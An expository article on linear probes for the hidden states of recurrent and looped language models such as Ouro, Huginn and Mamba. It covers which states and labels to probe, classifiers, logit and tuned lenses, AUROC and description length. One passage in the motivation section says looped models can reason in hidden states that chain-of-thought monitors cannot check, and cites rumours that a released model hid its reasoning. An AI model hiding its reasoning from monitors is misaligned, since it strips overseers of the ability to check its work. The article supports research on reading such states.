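# Linear probing of intermediate recurrent states in language models

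## Recurrent states and linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the internal states of a finished neural network to test whether they can read a piece of information from those states. The network stays frozen. In a language model, a probe can show when in the computation it becomes possible to read whether a noun is singular or plural, the running total of a sum, or the model's eventual answer. Recurrent models, which update a state by applying the same weights to it repeatedly, suit the method well because a single layer produces many successive states to compare.

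A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector using weights fixed during training. These intermediate vectors are the model's hidden states. Zhu, Wang and colleagues publicly released Ouro-1.4B, a language model with 1.4 billion weights, in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025). Each of its hidden states is 2,048 numbers long, and a person can learn very little by looking at the numbers.

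In an ordinary, or untied, transformer, each layer has its own weights and runs once per token, so no state is recurrent in depth. Recurrent models commonly either carry a state through the text and update it at each token, or pass a token's state through the same layers several times before making a prediction.

### From word to word

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, dates from the 1990s and dominated text generation until transformers arrived in 2017. Pöppel, Prudnikova and colleagues (2024), in *xLSTM*, write its core as two equations:

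cₜ = fₜ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ zₜ

hₜ = oₜ ψ(cₜ)

The subscript t counts time steps, each of which updates the state once, here for one token. The cell state c is the memory. The new content z comes from the current token and the previous hidden state h, and the function ψ keeps the values within bounds. The other three letters are gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1. The forget gate f sets how much of the old memory is kept, the input gate i sets how much new content is added, and the output gate o sets how much of the memory passes into h. The network recomputes each gate at every step. *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) gives the input gate as iₜ = σ(Wᵢ hₜ₋₁ + Vᵢ xₜ), where x is the current token's vector, W and V are learned weights, and σ maps the result into the range from 0 to 1.

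When the forget gate f is 1 and the input gate i is 0, the cell keeps its content unchanged. An LSTM could therefore store the fact that the subject was plural through a long relative clause until the verb comes. If the output gate is closed in the meantime, that fact is in the cell state c but not in the hidden state h, so a researcher could find it by probing c but not by probing h.

State-space models such as Mamba have a simpler update. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, give the version in Mamba-2, the layer they set out to improve:

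hₜ = αₜ hₜ₋₁ + γₜ Bₜ xₜ

yₜ = Cₜᵀ hₜ

Here h is the memory and y is the output. The factor α, between 0 and 1, controls how fast the memory fades, γ and B control how the current input enters, and C selects what the layer passes on. If α stayed at 0.9, a token's contribution would shrink to about 35% after ten steps and 0.5% after fifty. In practice the model computes α from the current token, so the memory fades faster at some tokens than at others. Because the previous state enters only through multiplication by α, hardware can compute many steps in parallel. An LSTM does not allow this because its gates depend on the previous hidden state.

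The form of the state update also limits what a probe could find. On synthetic arithmetic tasks that require tracking a changing value, Mamba-2 did no better than random guessing, while Mamba-3, whose state behaves like complex numbers and can rotate as well as shrink, solved them almost perfectly. Mamba-2 and similar layers are widely used. Lahoti and colleagues point to several large hybrid models that combine them with ordinary attention, which lets a transformer layer draw on the states of earlier tokens.

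Models of this kind also have several layers, and each layer keeps its own memory. Mamba-130M, the small model in *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* (2026), has 24 layers. A layer and a time step together identify each memory state. "Layer 5, time step 12" means the memory of the fifth layer just after the twelfth token. For a twelve-token sentence, Mamba-130M has 24 × 12 = 288 of these states.

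### Through the same layers again

A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times on each token before it predicts the next one. Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers*, a survey of the field, put the basic design into three lines, which in slightly different letters are:

h₀ = P(x)

hᵣ₊₁ = F(hᵣ), for r = 0, …, n − 1

y = G(hₙ)

P turns the input into a starting state, the shared block F updates that state, and G turns the final state into a prediction. The index r counts loops, or passes through F. The model reads no new words between loops, and F uses the same weights each time, so only the state changes.

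In Ouro-1.4B the block F has 24 layers and the model runs it four times. That makes 96 layer evaluations for each token, a figure that Le and colleagues would call its effective recurrent depth (effective depth for short). Two coordinates again fix a point, this time layer and loop, and the place in the running count follows from them:

place = 24 × (loop − 1) + layer

Layer 8 on loop 1 is the 8th of the 96 points, and layer 8 on loop 4 is the 80th. The same weights produced both states, so one can ask whether layer 8 does the same thing on the fourth loop as on the first. This question does not arise in an untied transformer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) raises it for the 48-layer Ouro model. Each state also has a third coordinate, the token's position, because a looped transformer processes a whole text. A fifty-token prompt therefore produces 4,800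 states in Ouro-1.4B. Most studies fix the position, often at the last token of the prompt, and vary the layer and loop.

Released models differ in how the prompt gets into the loop. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, who compared eight of them, distinguish carry loops from re-read loops. In a carry loop, such as Ouro's, the prompt enters once, as the starting state, and the update is the one above. In a re-read loop the starting state is random noise, and a few separate layers turn the prompt into a vector e that the model supplies again on every loop:

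hᵣ₊₁ = F(hᵣ, e)

The difference matters to anyone who plots probe scores against loops. A probe on the starting state of a re-read loop has only noise to work with and can do no better than chance, whereas in a carry loop that state already contains the token itself. The models in their comparison, leaving out the variants of Ouro with extra training in reasoning, are:

| Model | Type of loop | Layers in the block | Layers outside it | Loops in training | Effective depth |
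|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | carry | 24 | none | 4 | 96 |
| Ouro-2.6B | carry | 48 | none | 4 | 192 |
| LoopUS-1.7B | carry | 25 | 3 | up to 20 | up to 500 |
| Parcae-1.3B | re-read | 8 | 16 | 8 on average | 64 |
| Huginn-3.5B | re-read | 4 | 4 | 32 on average | 128 |
| Rec-OLMo | re-read | 6 | 8 | 16 on average | 96 |

The last column counts only layers inside the loop. Some papers also count the layers outside it. For example, *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) lists Huginn with 132 layer applications, with 128 in the loop, two before it and two after.

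### Why anyone wants to read these states

Loops add computation without adding weights. Zhu and colleagues report that Ouro-1.4B roughly matches an untied model of four billion weights on most benchmarks. But a looped model can carry out some of its reasoning steps in its hidden states and write down only the answer, whereas a conventional reasoning model writes its steps in a chain of thought that a person or a monitoring program can check. As a proof of principle, Le and colleagues' survey describes a looped transformer that reproduces the output of m written steps in m loops, although the construction also needs extra token positions and a wider state.

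Olszowiec and colleagues note that written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what a model computes. Unwritten reasoning cannot be monitored this way at all. This concern reached a wider public in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra amid rumours that it was a looped transformer and that it hid its chain of thought. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) examines whether looping and a hidden chain of thought are related.

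Test scores cannot show whether a model reasons in its loops. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) had Ouro-1.4B answer GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, without writing any steps. Accuracy rose from 6.5% after one loop to 23% after four. Nearly all of the gain came on the second loop, where the model also improved on benchmarks without arithmetic, so the gain is not clear evidence of hidden calculation. Finding out whether the model computes intermediate values requires examining its recurrent states.

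### The linear probe

The linear probe comes from Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They took the state h at one layer of a trained image classifier and fitted a separate classifier to it, softmax(W h + b), which multiplies the state by a table of weights W, adds a constant b for each class, and turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Training the probe changes only W and b, not the network. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the probe's error on held-out images was 94% after the first of sixteen blocks and 31% after the last, with only one slight rise in between. Inception v3, another image classifier, showed the same steady increase in linear separability, the degree to which flat boundaries can divide the classes. Training pushes only the last layer to make its classes separable, so Alain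 and Bengio were surprised that separability also improved gradually across the earlier layers.

A linear probe can do better on a later layer than on an earlier one, which looks like a paradox. When each layer receives only the output of the one before, later layers cannot contain more information about the picture than earlier ones. But they can put that information in a more usable form. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion next to the contents of an image file in hexadecimal code. The code holds more information, but only the photograph would warn someone in time to run. A linear probe measures how well a weighted sum can extract the information from a layer. Even untrained layers can make this easier. In a small network for handwritten digits, layers with random weights cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

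In a recurrent language model, the information available at one position can grow. An LSTM receives a new word at every time step, and attention in a looped transformer brings in information from earlier tokens on every loop. Rising probe scores may therefore mean that new information has arrived or that the model has rearranged information that was already there.

Alain and Bengio left recurrent networks to future work, and other researchers probed them using what they called diagnostic classifiers. As with other networks, a researcher picks a label, fits one probe at each point, and looks for the point where the information needed for a prediction can be read off. Zhu and colleagues did this on Ouro, using the answer the model would give after each loop as the label. Passing the state through the model's own output head yields only next-token predictions, whereas a probe can be fitted to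 any label with a known value for each input, such as an intermediate sum or a part of speech.

### Present, readable and used

A milk carton carries a barcode with the product number printed underneath in digits. A shopper can read the digits but not the stripes, while the till scans only the stripes. Pasting a false number over the digits doesn't change what the till charges for, but covering the stripes with those from a bottle of wine makes it charge for wine.

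A value is *present* in a recurrent state if the state differs when the value differs. It is *readable* if a probe recovers it better than the probe's controls do, and *used* if changing it in the state changes what the model does. On a barcode label, for example, the product number is present in both the stripes and the printed digits, since both would differ for another product. A shopper can read only the digits, and the till uses only the stripes. The probe corresponds to the shopper, and the rest of the model to the till.

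A value must be present to be readable or used, but it can be either one without the other. Readability depends on the reader, so "not readable" always means "not readable by this kind of reader". Use depends on the situation, so a value that has no effect in one situation may have one in another. Philosophers have drawn a similar distinction. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's 2023 criteria for calling a pattern of activity a representation, which require that the system use the information the pattern carries and that the pattern could in principle be wrong.

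Merin's experiments separated the three in real models. In one, Merin took many word problems and made ten copies of each that differed only in the last digit of one number. Within each set of copies, any difference between states after that digit must come from the digit. After subtracting each set's average state, a linear probe identified the digit at the last token of the prompt with an accuracy of 0.92 to 0.97 across the states tested in Ouro-1.4B. A standard probe, which uses one prompt at a time and was tested on kinds of problem absent from its training data, scored 0.15 to 0.23, where chance is 0.10. Training on more data (5,249 questions) raised the best single-prompt accuracy to 0.36. The digit was present even though single-prompt probes usually failed to identify it, so a low score from such a probe is poor evidence that a value is missing.

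High probe scores can also mislead. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin gave Qwen2.5-7B, an untied transformer, sentences of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". To complete one, the model has to work out the country, which the text never names. From layer 12 on, a probe at the last token identified the country with an accuracy of 0.92 to 1.00, but replacing the whole state there with the state from a different prompt did not change the answer. The model had used the country earlier, at the city's name, so the probe was reading a correct value that no longer affected the output.

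In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer in 73.9% of trials where the model had just given a wrong one, compared with about 2% for guessing. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) also found many puzzle features linearly readable in the states of a recurrent network that solves sudokus and mazes. But removing the directions used by the probes affected the network's performance about as much as removing random directions, and far less than replacing a whole state.

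## Fitting a probe: which state, which label, which classifier

To fit a linear probe, a researcher runs the frozen model on many prompts, stores some of its states, labels each one, trains a classifier on most of them and tests it on the rest. Each step involves a choice, and some of these choices can change the score from near-perfect to no better than guessing.

### Which state

Researchers usually store states with a hook, a short piece of code that copies a layer's output when the layer runs. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, warn that in a looped transformer, standard recording code keeps only the copy from the last loop, without raising an error. They gave every run of every layer its own number, so their software could treat Ouro-2.6B as 192 separate layers.

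The researcher must also choose a token position. The last token of the prompt is a natural place to look for an answer, because the model has received the whole question and has not yet written anything, but it can be a poor place to look for other information. When Merin probed for a digit copied from the question, a standard probe identified it perfectly at the digit's own token but did no better than chance from three tokens later onward. In *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) probed models that answer questions by following a chain of memorised facts. The prompt names a starting entity and a series of relations, and the probes could read each intermediate entity at the token for the relation that leads to it.

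Some researchers average states across tokens instead of choosing one position. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* averages them over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning. This gives one vector for a text of any length, but it dilutes features present at only a few tokens, so a feature present at one token in a hundred enters the average at a hundredth of its strength.

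### Which label

Suppose a looped transformer with four loops receives the prompt "(3 + 4) × 2 =". It would answer 12 if someone stopped it after loop 2, and it answers 14 after loop 4. A researcher could attach any of five labels to the state at the last prompt token:

| Label | Value here | What a probe for it tests |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answer after loop 2 | 12 | Whether the state determines what the model would answer on that loop |
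| The correct answer | 14 | Whether the right answer is readable, even when the model gives another |
| An intermediate value | 7 | Whether a step on the way to the answer is readable |
| Whether the model will be right | yes | Whether success is predictable in advance |
| A later token | 4, the second digit | Whether the state holds more than the next token |

Using the model's own answer as the label requires no answer key, so it also works for questions whose answers people would dispute. If a model gets 95% of a test right, its answer and the correct answer match on 95% of the prompts, so a probe that predicts one will usually predict the other.

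A probe for correct answers could learn facts the model does not know. Massoli and colleagues guarded against this with invented biographies whose details were random. They trained the model on 95% of the people and fitted their probe on 60%. The probe did nearly as well on the other 35% whom the model had memorised. On the last 5%, whom the model had never seen, it did worse than uniform guessing, so it was not supplying the facts itself.

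Using intermediate values as labels requires a task in which every step has a known result. Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, gave small transformers the links of a ring of 16 nodes in shuffled order and asked for the node a given number of steps from a starting point. Each node along the way can serve as a label, but only if the model follows the links forwards. Twelve steps forward lead to the same node as four steps back, and a model that went backwards would pass none of the labelled nodes before the last. Sesodia and colleagues therefore concentrated on walks of at most eight steps and checked separately that one of their models went forwards on a longer walk.

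Labels for whether the model will be right depend on how the researcher collects and marks the answers. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, 60.6% of answers to 600 school-level maths problems were marked correct under a limit of 224 tokens. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that the marking program could parse were correct. Many of the original answers had been labelled wrong only because the model reached the token limit, so a probe trained on those labels would have learned partly to predict long answers.

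In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried to predict later tokens from the states of GPT-J-6B, an untied transformer. For example, the model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New" and then "York", and they tried to predict "York" from the state at "in". Across many texts, their best linear readout matched the model's second token 29% of the time. Inserting the same state into a different prompt that they had optimised for this task raised the figure to 48%. The states therefore held more information about the second token than the linear readouts could recover.

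### Which classifier

For a yes-or-no label, the usual linear probe is logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the state h by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the score s into a probability:

s = w · h + b

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Suppose a state has only two numbers and the label is whether a noun is plural. With weights (2, −1) and bias b = −0.5, the state (1.0, 0.4) gets the score 2 × 1.0 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.1, for a plural probability of 0.75. The state (0.2, 0.9) gets the score 2 × 0.2 − 0.9 − 0.5 = −1.0, for a probability of 0.27. The probe predicts "plural" whenever the score is above zero, so its boundary is the line 2h₁ − h₂ = 0.5.

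With more than two classes, researchers use the softmax classifier of Alain and Bengio, written out here for a class k with weights wₖ and constant bₖ:

p(k | h) = exp(wₖ · h + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · h + bⱼ)

Fitting means finding the weights that minimise a loss over the n training examples, where yᵢ is the correct label for state hᵢ:

L = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | hᵢ) + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the cross-entropy, which is small when the probe gives the correct labels high probability. The second is the L2 penalty, the sum of the squared weights times a fixed factor λ, which keeps the weights from growing without limit. If the first noun above is plural and the second singular, the probe gives the correct labels probabilities of 0.75 and 0.73, so the average cross-entropy is 0.30. Doubling all the weights and the constant leaves the boundary where it was but cuts the cross-entropy to 0.12. Whenever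 a flat boundary separates the training examples perfectly, the cross-entropy keeps falling as the weights grow, so no finite weights minimize it. With λ = 0.02, the penalty is 0.10 for the original weights and 0.40 for the doubled ones, so doubling raises the total loss from 0.40 to 0.52.

The penalty makes the scale of each coordinate matter. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) points out that a few coordinates of a transformer's hidden state often vary far more than the others. A coordinate whose values are 100 times smaller needs a weight 100 times larger to have the same effect, and the penalty on that weight is 10,000 times larger. Researchers therefore usually standardise the states first by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

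Many also reduce the number of coordinates with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the states vary most. Merin's standard probe keeps 256 directions. PCA ignores the label, so it can discard a small but informative difference. This happened in earlier versions of *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, which compressed 24,576 hidden coordinates together with a few simple measurements, such as the model's confidence in its output. The simple measurements received about 0.01% of the weight, and the combined probe performed as if they were missing. The later version compresses only the hidden states and adds the other measurements afterwards.

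The last step is to test the probe on held-out data. Researchers split the data by group, because near-copies of a test example in the training data would inflate the score. Merin kept each kind of word problem entirely in training or entirely in testing, and chose the penalty strength using further splits within the training data. Sesodia and colleagues asked five questions about each ring, so they split by ring, with 4,000 rings for training and 1,000 for testing. The means, standard deviations and principal components should also come from the training data alone.

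Some labels compare two answers, A and B, to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* ranks such pairs using the score w · (h_A − h_B), with no constant term. Swapping the answers only reverses the sign, so the probe cannot favour whichever answer comes first.

### Three ways to read the same state

A lens decodes a state with the model's own output head instead of a newly trained classifier. In the formulas below, N is the model's final normalisation and U is its output matrix, which gives each token in the vocabulary a score.

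| Readout | Formula | What training changes | What training aims at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | softmax(W h + b) | W and b | Any label the researcher chooses |
| Logit lens | softmax(U N(h)) | Nothing | No training |
| Tuned lens | softmax(U N(A h + c)) | A and c | Usually the model's final prediction |

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, relies on the way transformers update their states. In most of them, each layer adds something to the state it receives:

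hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ)

The final state is therefore the current state plus all later updates, and the logit lens leaves those updates out. This works badly if the updates are far from zero on average, or if later layers arrange the same information differently. Belrose and colleagues found that, at most layers of the untied model GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average prediction from the logit lens differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final predictions of a small and a large model from another family differed by 0.0068 bits.

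The tuned lens adds a learned correction. The vector c makes up for the average of the missing updates, and the matrix A converts the layer's representation into one the output head can use. Training adjusts both to bring the lens's prediction as close as possible to the model's final prediction. Because the target is the model's output rather than the truth, training doesn't push the lens to learn facts that the model lacks.

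Reusing the output head also leaves fewer weights to train. For a state of 2,048 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, A has about 4 million entries, while a fresh probe over the vocabulary would need about 100 million. Belrose and colleagues found that a fresh probe took longer to train and often predicted worse. The gain in accuracy depends on the label, however. At the best layer of GPT-J-6B, Pal and colleagues matched the model's next token 98% of the time with a linear map followed by the model's head, and 86% of the time with a linear map straight to the vocabulary. For the token after that, the two methods matched it 29% and 28% of the time.

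Two readouts of the same state can score very differently. On the invented biographies, Massoli and colleagues compared the logit lens with a tuned lens they trained on the correct answers. They scored both in readable bits, which here measure how much better a readout does than uniform guessing. Across eight models trained only on their final output, the logit lens scored between −94 and −1.2 bits after the first loop, and the tuned lens scored between −0.6 and 5.3. A score of −94 means that the readout gave the correct answers almost no probability. Both lenses read the same states, so the gap came from the format of the information and does not measure how much was missing.

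Training can make intermediate states readable by the output head. Ouro's training applies the output head at the end of every loop, and the logit lens works well at those points. In Ouro-2.6B, Wang and Reid found that the lens's top token agreed with the model's final choice up to 92% of the time at the ends of the first three loops. Agreement was only 71% one layer before the end of the last loop, although that state is closer to the final output. Huginn's training doesn't apply the output head after every loop. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) got meaningless words from some of Huginn's states with the logit lens, but got sensible numbers from the same states when they ran the model's last two layers first.

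A linear probe can also recover information that does not show in the output head's predictions. In the ring task, Sesodia and colleagues used the logit lens, applying the output head after each loop of a model with four layers and eight loops. The head predicted the node the walk had just reached and never put more than 10% probability on nodes already passed. Linear probes could still identify a passed node for about two more loops. A researcher using only the logit lens would have concluded that the model erased each node as soon as the walk moved on.

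A lens's results also depend on which state it targets. Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, used least squares to fit a linear map from each layer's state to the final state, without using the model's predictions. In BERT, an untied model that fills in missing words, 85% of the top suggestions from this map suited the sentence, compared with 53% when they left the states unchanged. Wang and Reid calculated their correction from the model's derivatives, which show how a small change in one state alters a later one. Their lens produced punctuation throughout the first three loops when they aimed it at Ouro's final state, but meaningful words from loop 2 onwards when they aimed it at the end of each loop.

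### One probe for each loop, or one for all

Most studies fit a separate probe at every layer and loop. Sesodia and colleagues studied eight-step walks over 32 layer evaluations, which gave 33 states, including the starting one. With a probe for each of eight labels at every state, they needed 264 probes. Separate fitting lets each probe adapt to its state, but two probes can score equally well while relying on different directions in the state, so we can't tell from their scores alone whether the model stores a value the same way on each loop.

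A shared probe, fitted to the states from all loops together, has more training data and tests whether the loops share a direction. But it can fail even when they do, because the states may shift between loops. Suppose the two-number states above all move by (0.6, 0) from one loop to the next. The scores rise from 1.1 and −1.0 to 2.3 and 0.2, so the probe classifies both nouns as plural. The plural noun still scores higher, but the boundary is in the wrong place. Standardising each loop's states separately would fix this.

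Another option is to fit a probe on one loop and apply it unchanged to another. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* did this with its ranking probes. On loop 4, probes from loop 1 picked a best answer 11 to 21 percentage points less often than probes trained on loop 4. But on loop 1, probes from loop 4 did about as well as probes trained on loop 1 at two of the three layers tested. The model therefore stored the information along largely the same direction in both loops, and the signal on loop 1 was probably too weak for a probe to find that direction accurately. Testing only the loop 1 probes on loop 4 would have wrongly suggested that the model had changed how it stored the information.

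## Comparing probe scores across layers and loops

Fitting a probe at every layer and loop of Ouro-1.4B gives 96 scores for one label at one token position. Researchers usually plot these scores against depth and read a location from the curve, such as "the answer becomes readable on the second loop". The location depends on the measure and threshold they choose, and some bumps in the curve are noise.

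### Accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of held-out examples that a probe labels correctly. It means little unless compared with the accuracy of guessing without the state. With K equally common classes, guessing is right 1/K of the time, or about 6% for a ring of 16 nodes. With unequal classes, always guessing the most common one does better. In one GSM8K test in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, 1,822 of 1,907 held-out answers were correct, so labeling every answer "correct" would have scored 95.5%. The same strategy would have scored 50% on balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each class.

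Always guessing the most common class can be too weak a baseline. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) probed for the number of times a given letter occurs in a word. Guessing the most common count was right 27% of the time, but a classifier given only the set of letters in the word, with no hidden states, reached 40%. They therefore report how far the probe's accuracy exceeds that of the best classifier of this kind. Selectivity instead subtracts the accuracy on random or shuffled labels.

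The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) suits yes-or-no labels and uses the probe's scores rather than its decisions. When the label is whether an answer is correct, AUROC is the fraction of pairs of a correct and a wrong answer in which the correct one scores higher, with ties counting as half. Suppose a probe gives three correct answers the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong answers 0.6 and 0.2. The correct answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

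A probe that gives every example the same score has an AUROC of 0.5, no matter how unequal the classes are. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) rejects the common advice to avoid AUROC when one class is rare. On the GSM8K answers above, the hidden-state probe had an AUROC of 0.632, which shows its modest ability far better than an accuracy near 95% would.

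AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring all five scores above would leave it at 0.83. It can therefore stay high even when the probe's decision boundary is in the wrong place. In the earlier example of a state that shifts between loops, the probe's accuracy fell from 100% to 50%, but its AUROC stayed at 1. This makes AUROC better for testing whether two loops share a direction, while accuracy is better for testing whether a probe trained on one loop would work unchanged on another.

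A probe's advantage over a baseline also depends on which pairs of answers are compared. On a set of logic questions, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* compared the hidden-state probe with a baseline that used the model's confidence and features of the question, such as its length. Across all answers, the probe had an AUROC of 0.683 and the baseline 0.681. On pairs of answers to the same question, where the question's features cannot help, the probe scored 0.740 and the baseline about 0.52.

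Neither measure can rank layers when all their scores are near the maximum, and a flat curve near 1 may only mean that the label is too easy to predict. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) found AUROC close to 1 at every layer of GPT-2 Small and BERT on an easy test of biased text. On a harder test, the layers differed, and layer 1 or 2 was best in five of eight cases.

### Readable bits and description length

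Accuracy treats a narrow miss and a confident error alike. Readable bits use the probabilities:

M(t) = H₀ − CE(t)

The readable information at depth t, in bits, is M(t) = H₀ − CE(t), where H₀ is the entropy of the label and CE(t) is the probe's average cross-entropy. A fact with 200 equally likely values, such as the birth city in the invented biographies of Massoli and colleagues, carries log₂ 200 = 7.64 bits. If the probe's cross-entropy is 2.64 bits, 5.0 bits are readable. The probe then typically assigns the right city a probability of 0.16, which is 2⁵ = 32 times the 0.005 of a uniform guess. If it assigned the right city a probability of 0.001, which is worse than a uniform guess, its cross-entropy would be 9.97 bits and M would be −2.3.

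A score in bits can be close to its maximum even when accuracy is well below 100%. Massoli and colleagues' models ended with about 8.93 of a possible 9.32 readable bits, averaged over five facts per person, but answered only about 80% of queries exactly. A model that was certain of the right answer to 60% of queries and split evenly between two candidates on the rest would produce similar figures, losing 0.4 bits on average and getting 80% right.

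M also depends on the choice of H₀. Massoli and colleagues set H₀ to 16.04 bits because there are 67,200 possible birth dates. But one of their test groups had only 7,000 people, whose birth dates can carry at most log₂ 7,000 = 12.77 bits. They therefore treat M as an improvement over uniform guessing rather than a strict lower bound on the information in the state. Raw bits also can't be compared between labels, since eight bits is about half the information in a birth date but more than all the information in a birth city.

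None of these measures counts how much data the probe needed. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed one that does. Imagine a sender who has the states and their labels, and a receiver who has only the states. The sender transmits the first block of labels with no help from a probe, at log₂ K bits each. Both then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue to the end. The total is the description length:

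L = n₁ log₂ K + Σₛ nₛ CEₛ, for s = 2, 3, …

Here nₛ is the number of labels in block s, and CEₛ is the cross-entropy on block s for a probe trained on all earlier blocks.

Suppose 1,000 labels with four classes are encoded in blocks of 100, 400 and 500. The first block takes 200 bits. After training on 100 examples, a probe on an early layer has a cross-entropy of 1.0 bit per label, and a probe on a late layer has 0.3. After 500 examples, both have 0.2. Encoding all the labels therefore takes 200 + 400 + 100 = 700 bits with the early layer and 200 + 120 + 100 = 420 bits with the late layer. Both probes end up with the same cross-entropy, but the label is easier to learn from the late layer.

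Voita and Titov compared accuracy with description length on ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs, using a small neural network as the probe. On ELMo's lowest layer, the probe was 93.7% accurate at labelling parts of speech and 96.3% accurate at predicting tags assigned to words at random. Description length ranked the two tasks correctly, at 173,000 bits for the real tags and 302,000 for the random ones. Accuracy also failed to rank the two upper layers consistently. With one random seed for the probe, the first scored 97.48% and the second 97.31%, but with another seed they scored 97.38% and 97.48%. The gap between their description lengths stayed large across five seeds.

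Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* that ranking states by description length can give different results depending on the size of the dataset. Suppose one state holds a copy of the label that is right 90% of the time, while another holds the exact label in a form that takes many examples to learn. The first scores better on a small dataset and the second on a large one, by both accuracy and description length. Whitney and colleagues suggest fixing a target loss and measuring how difficult it is to reach.

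*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) instead subtracts the number of bits needed to encode the labels with the fully trained predictor. If the final probes in the example above need 0.2 bits per label, this removes 200 bits from each total, leaving 500 for the early layer and 220 for the late one. Donoway and colleagues designed the measure for fine-tuning, but their advice also applies to probing. Because the total depends on the order of the examples, they recommend using the same order throughout a comparison or averaging over several.

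### From a curve to a location

To get a location from a curve, researchers choose a threshold and report the first depth at which the score reaches it. Sesodia and colleagues use a fixed one. In their ring task, the onset of a node is the first layer where selectivity reaches 0.5. Massoli and colleagues use a relative one. Their completion depth is the point where readable bits first reach 95% of their own final value, and they also report the 50% point. Two invented models with six loops show how much the choice matters:

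| Model | Loop 1 | Loop 2 | Loop 3 | Loop 4 | Loop 5 | Loop 6 | Reaches 0.5 | Reaches 50% of final | Reaches 95% of final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 5.6 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | never | 3.2 | 3.9 |

The fractional loop numbers come from linear interpolation between neighbouring loops. For model A, 95% of the final score is 0.76. Its score is 0.70 at loop 5 and 0.80 at loop 6, so the interpolated score reaches 0.76 at loop 5.6. Model A reaches its threshold earlier than model B under the 50% rule, but later under the 95% rule. The relative rules also don't show that B's final score is only half of A's, and the fixed rule doesn't detect B's jump at loop 4.

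Real curves also allow more than one choice of onset. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a probe for an unusual type of response in a 70-billion-parameter model beat shuffled labels at every layer from 4 onward. Its balanced accuracy reached 0.74 at layer 20 and levelled off at 0.83 to 0.87 from layer 36. One could defend layer 4 or layer 36 as the place where the information appears. Beating shuffled labels is itself a threshold, and the first layer to pass it tends to be earlier when the test set is larger, because more data can confirm a smaller advantage. A fixed threshold can also make a weak signal count as absent. In one of Sesodia and colleagues' models, the selectivity for two intermediate nodes peaked at 0.33 and 0.30. Under their rule those nodes never become readable, but with a threshold of 0.25 both would have an onset.

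Probing a looped model only at the end of each loop tends to give late onsets. Sesodia and colleagues probed a model with four-layer loops this way, then after every layer. The onsets of two nodes moved from layers 12 and 16 to layers 11 and 15, although the second run also split the data differently. If the score is already above the threshold at the first probe, it may have crossed at any earlier point.

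Interpolation assumes that the score rises evenly within a loop, but it gives finer locations and avoids exaggerating small differences. For example, when Massoli and colleagues restricted how much their tuned lens could change the state, one model's completion depth moved from 1.99 to 2.28 loops. Counted in whole loops, it would have moved from 2 to 3.

### Models of different depth

Loop 3 of four and loop 3 of eight are different stages of a computation, so researchers often divide a location by the model's effective depth. The resulting fraction shows how a model spreads its work over the loops available, while the raw count of loops or layer evaluations shows how much computation it needed. Massoli and colleagues trained models with an 11-layer block and either four or eight loops. With 20,000 biographies to memorise, the four-loop model reached completion after 1.99 loops (about 22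 layer evaluations) and the eight-loop model after 3.86 (about 42). As fractions of effective depth, these are almost equal, at 50% and 48%. With 100,000 biographies, the eight-loop model finished at a smaller fraction of its depth than the four-loop model (84% against 94%) but took more loops (6.73 against 3.77).

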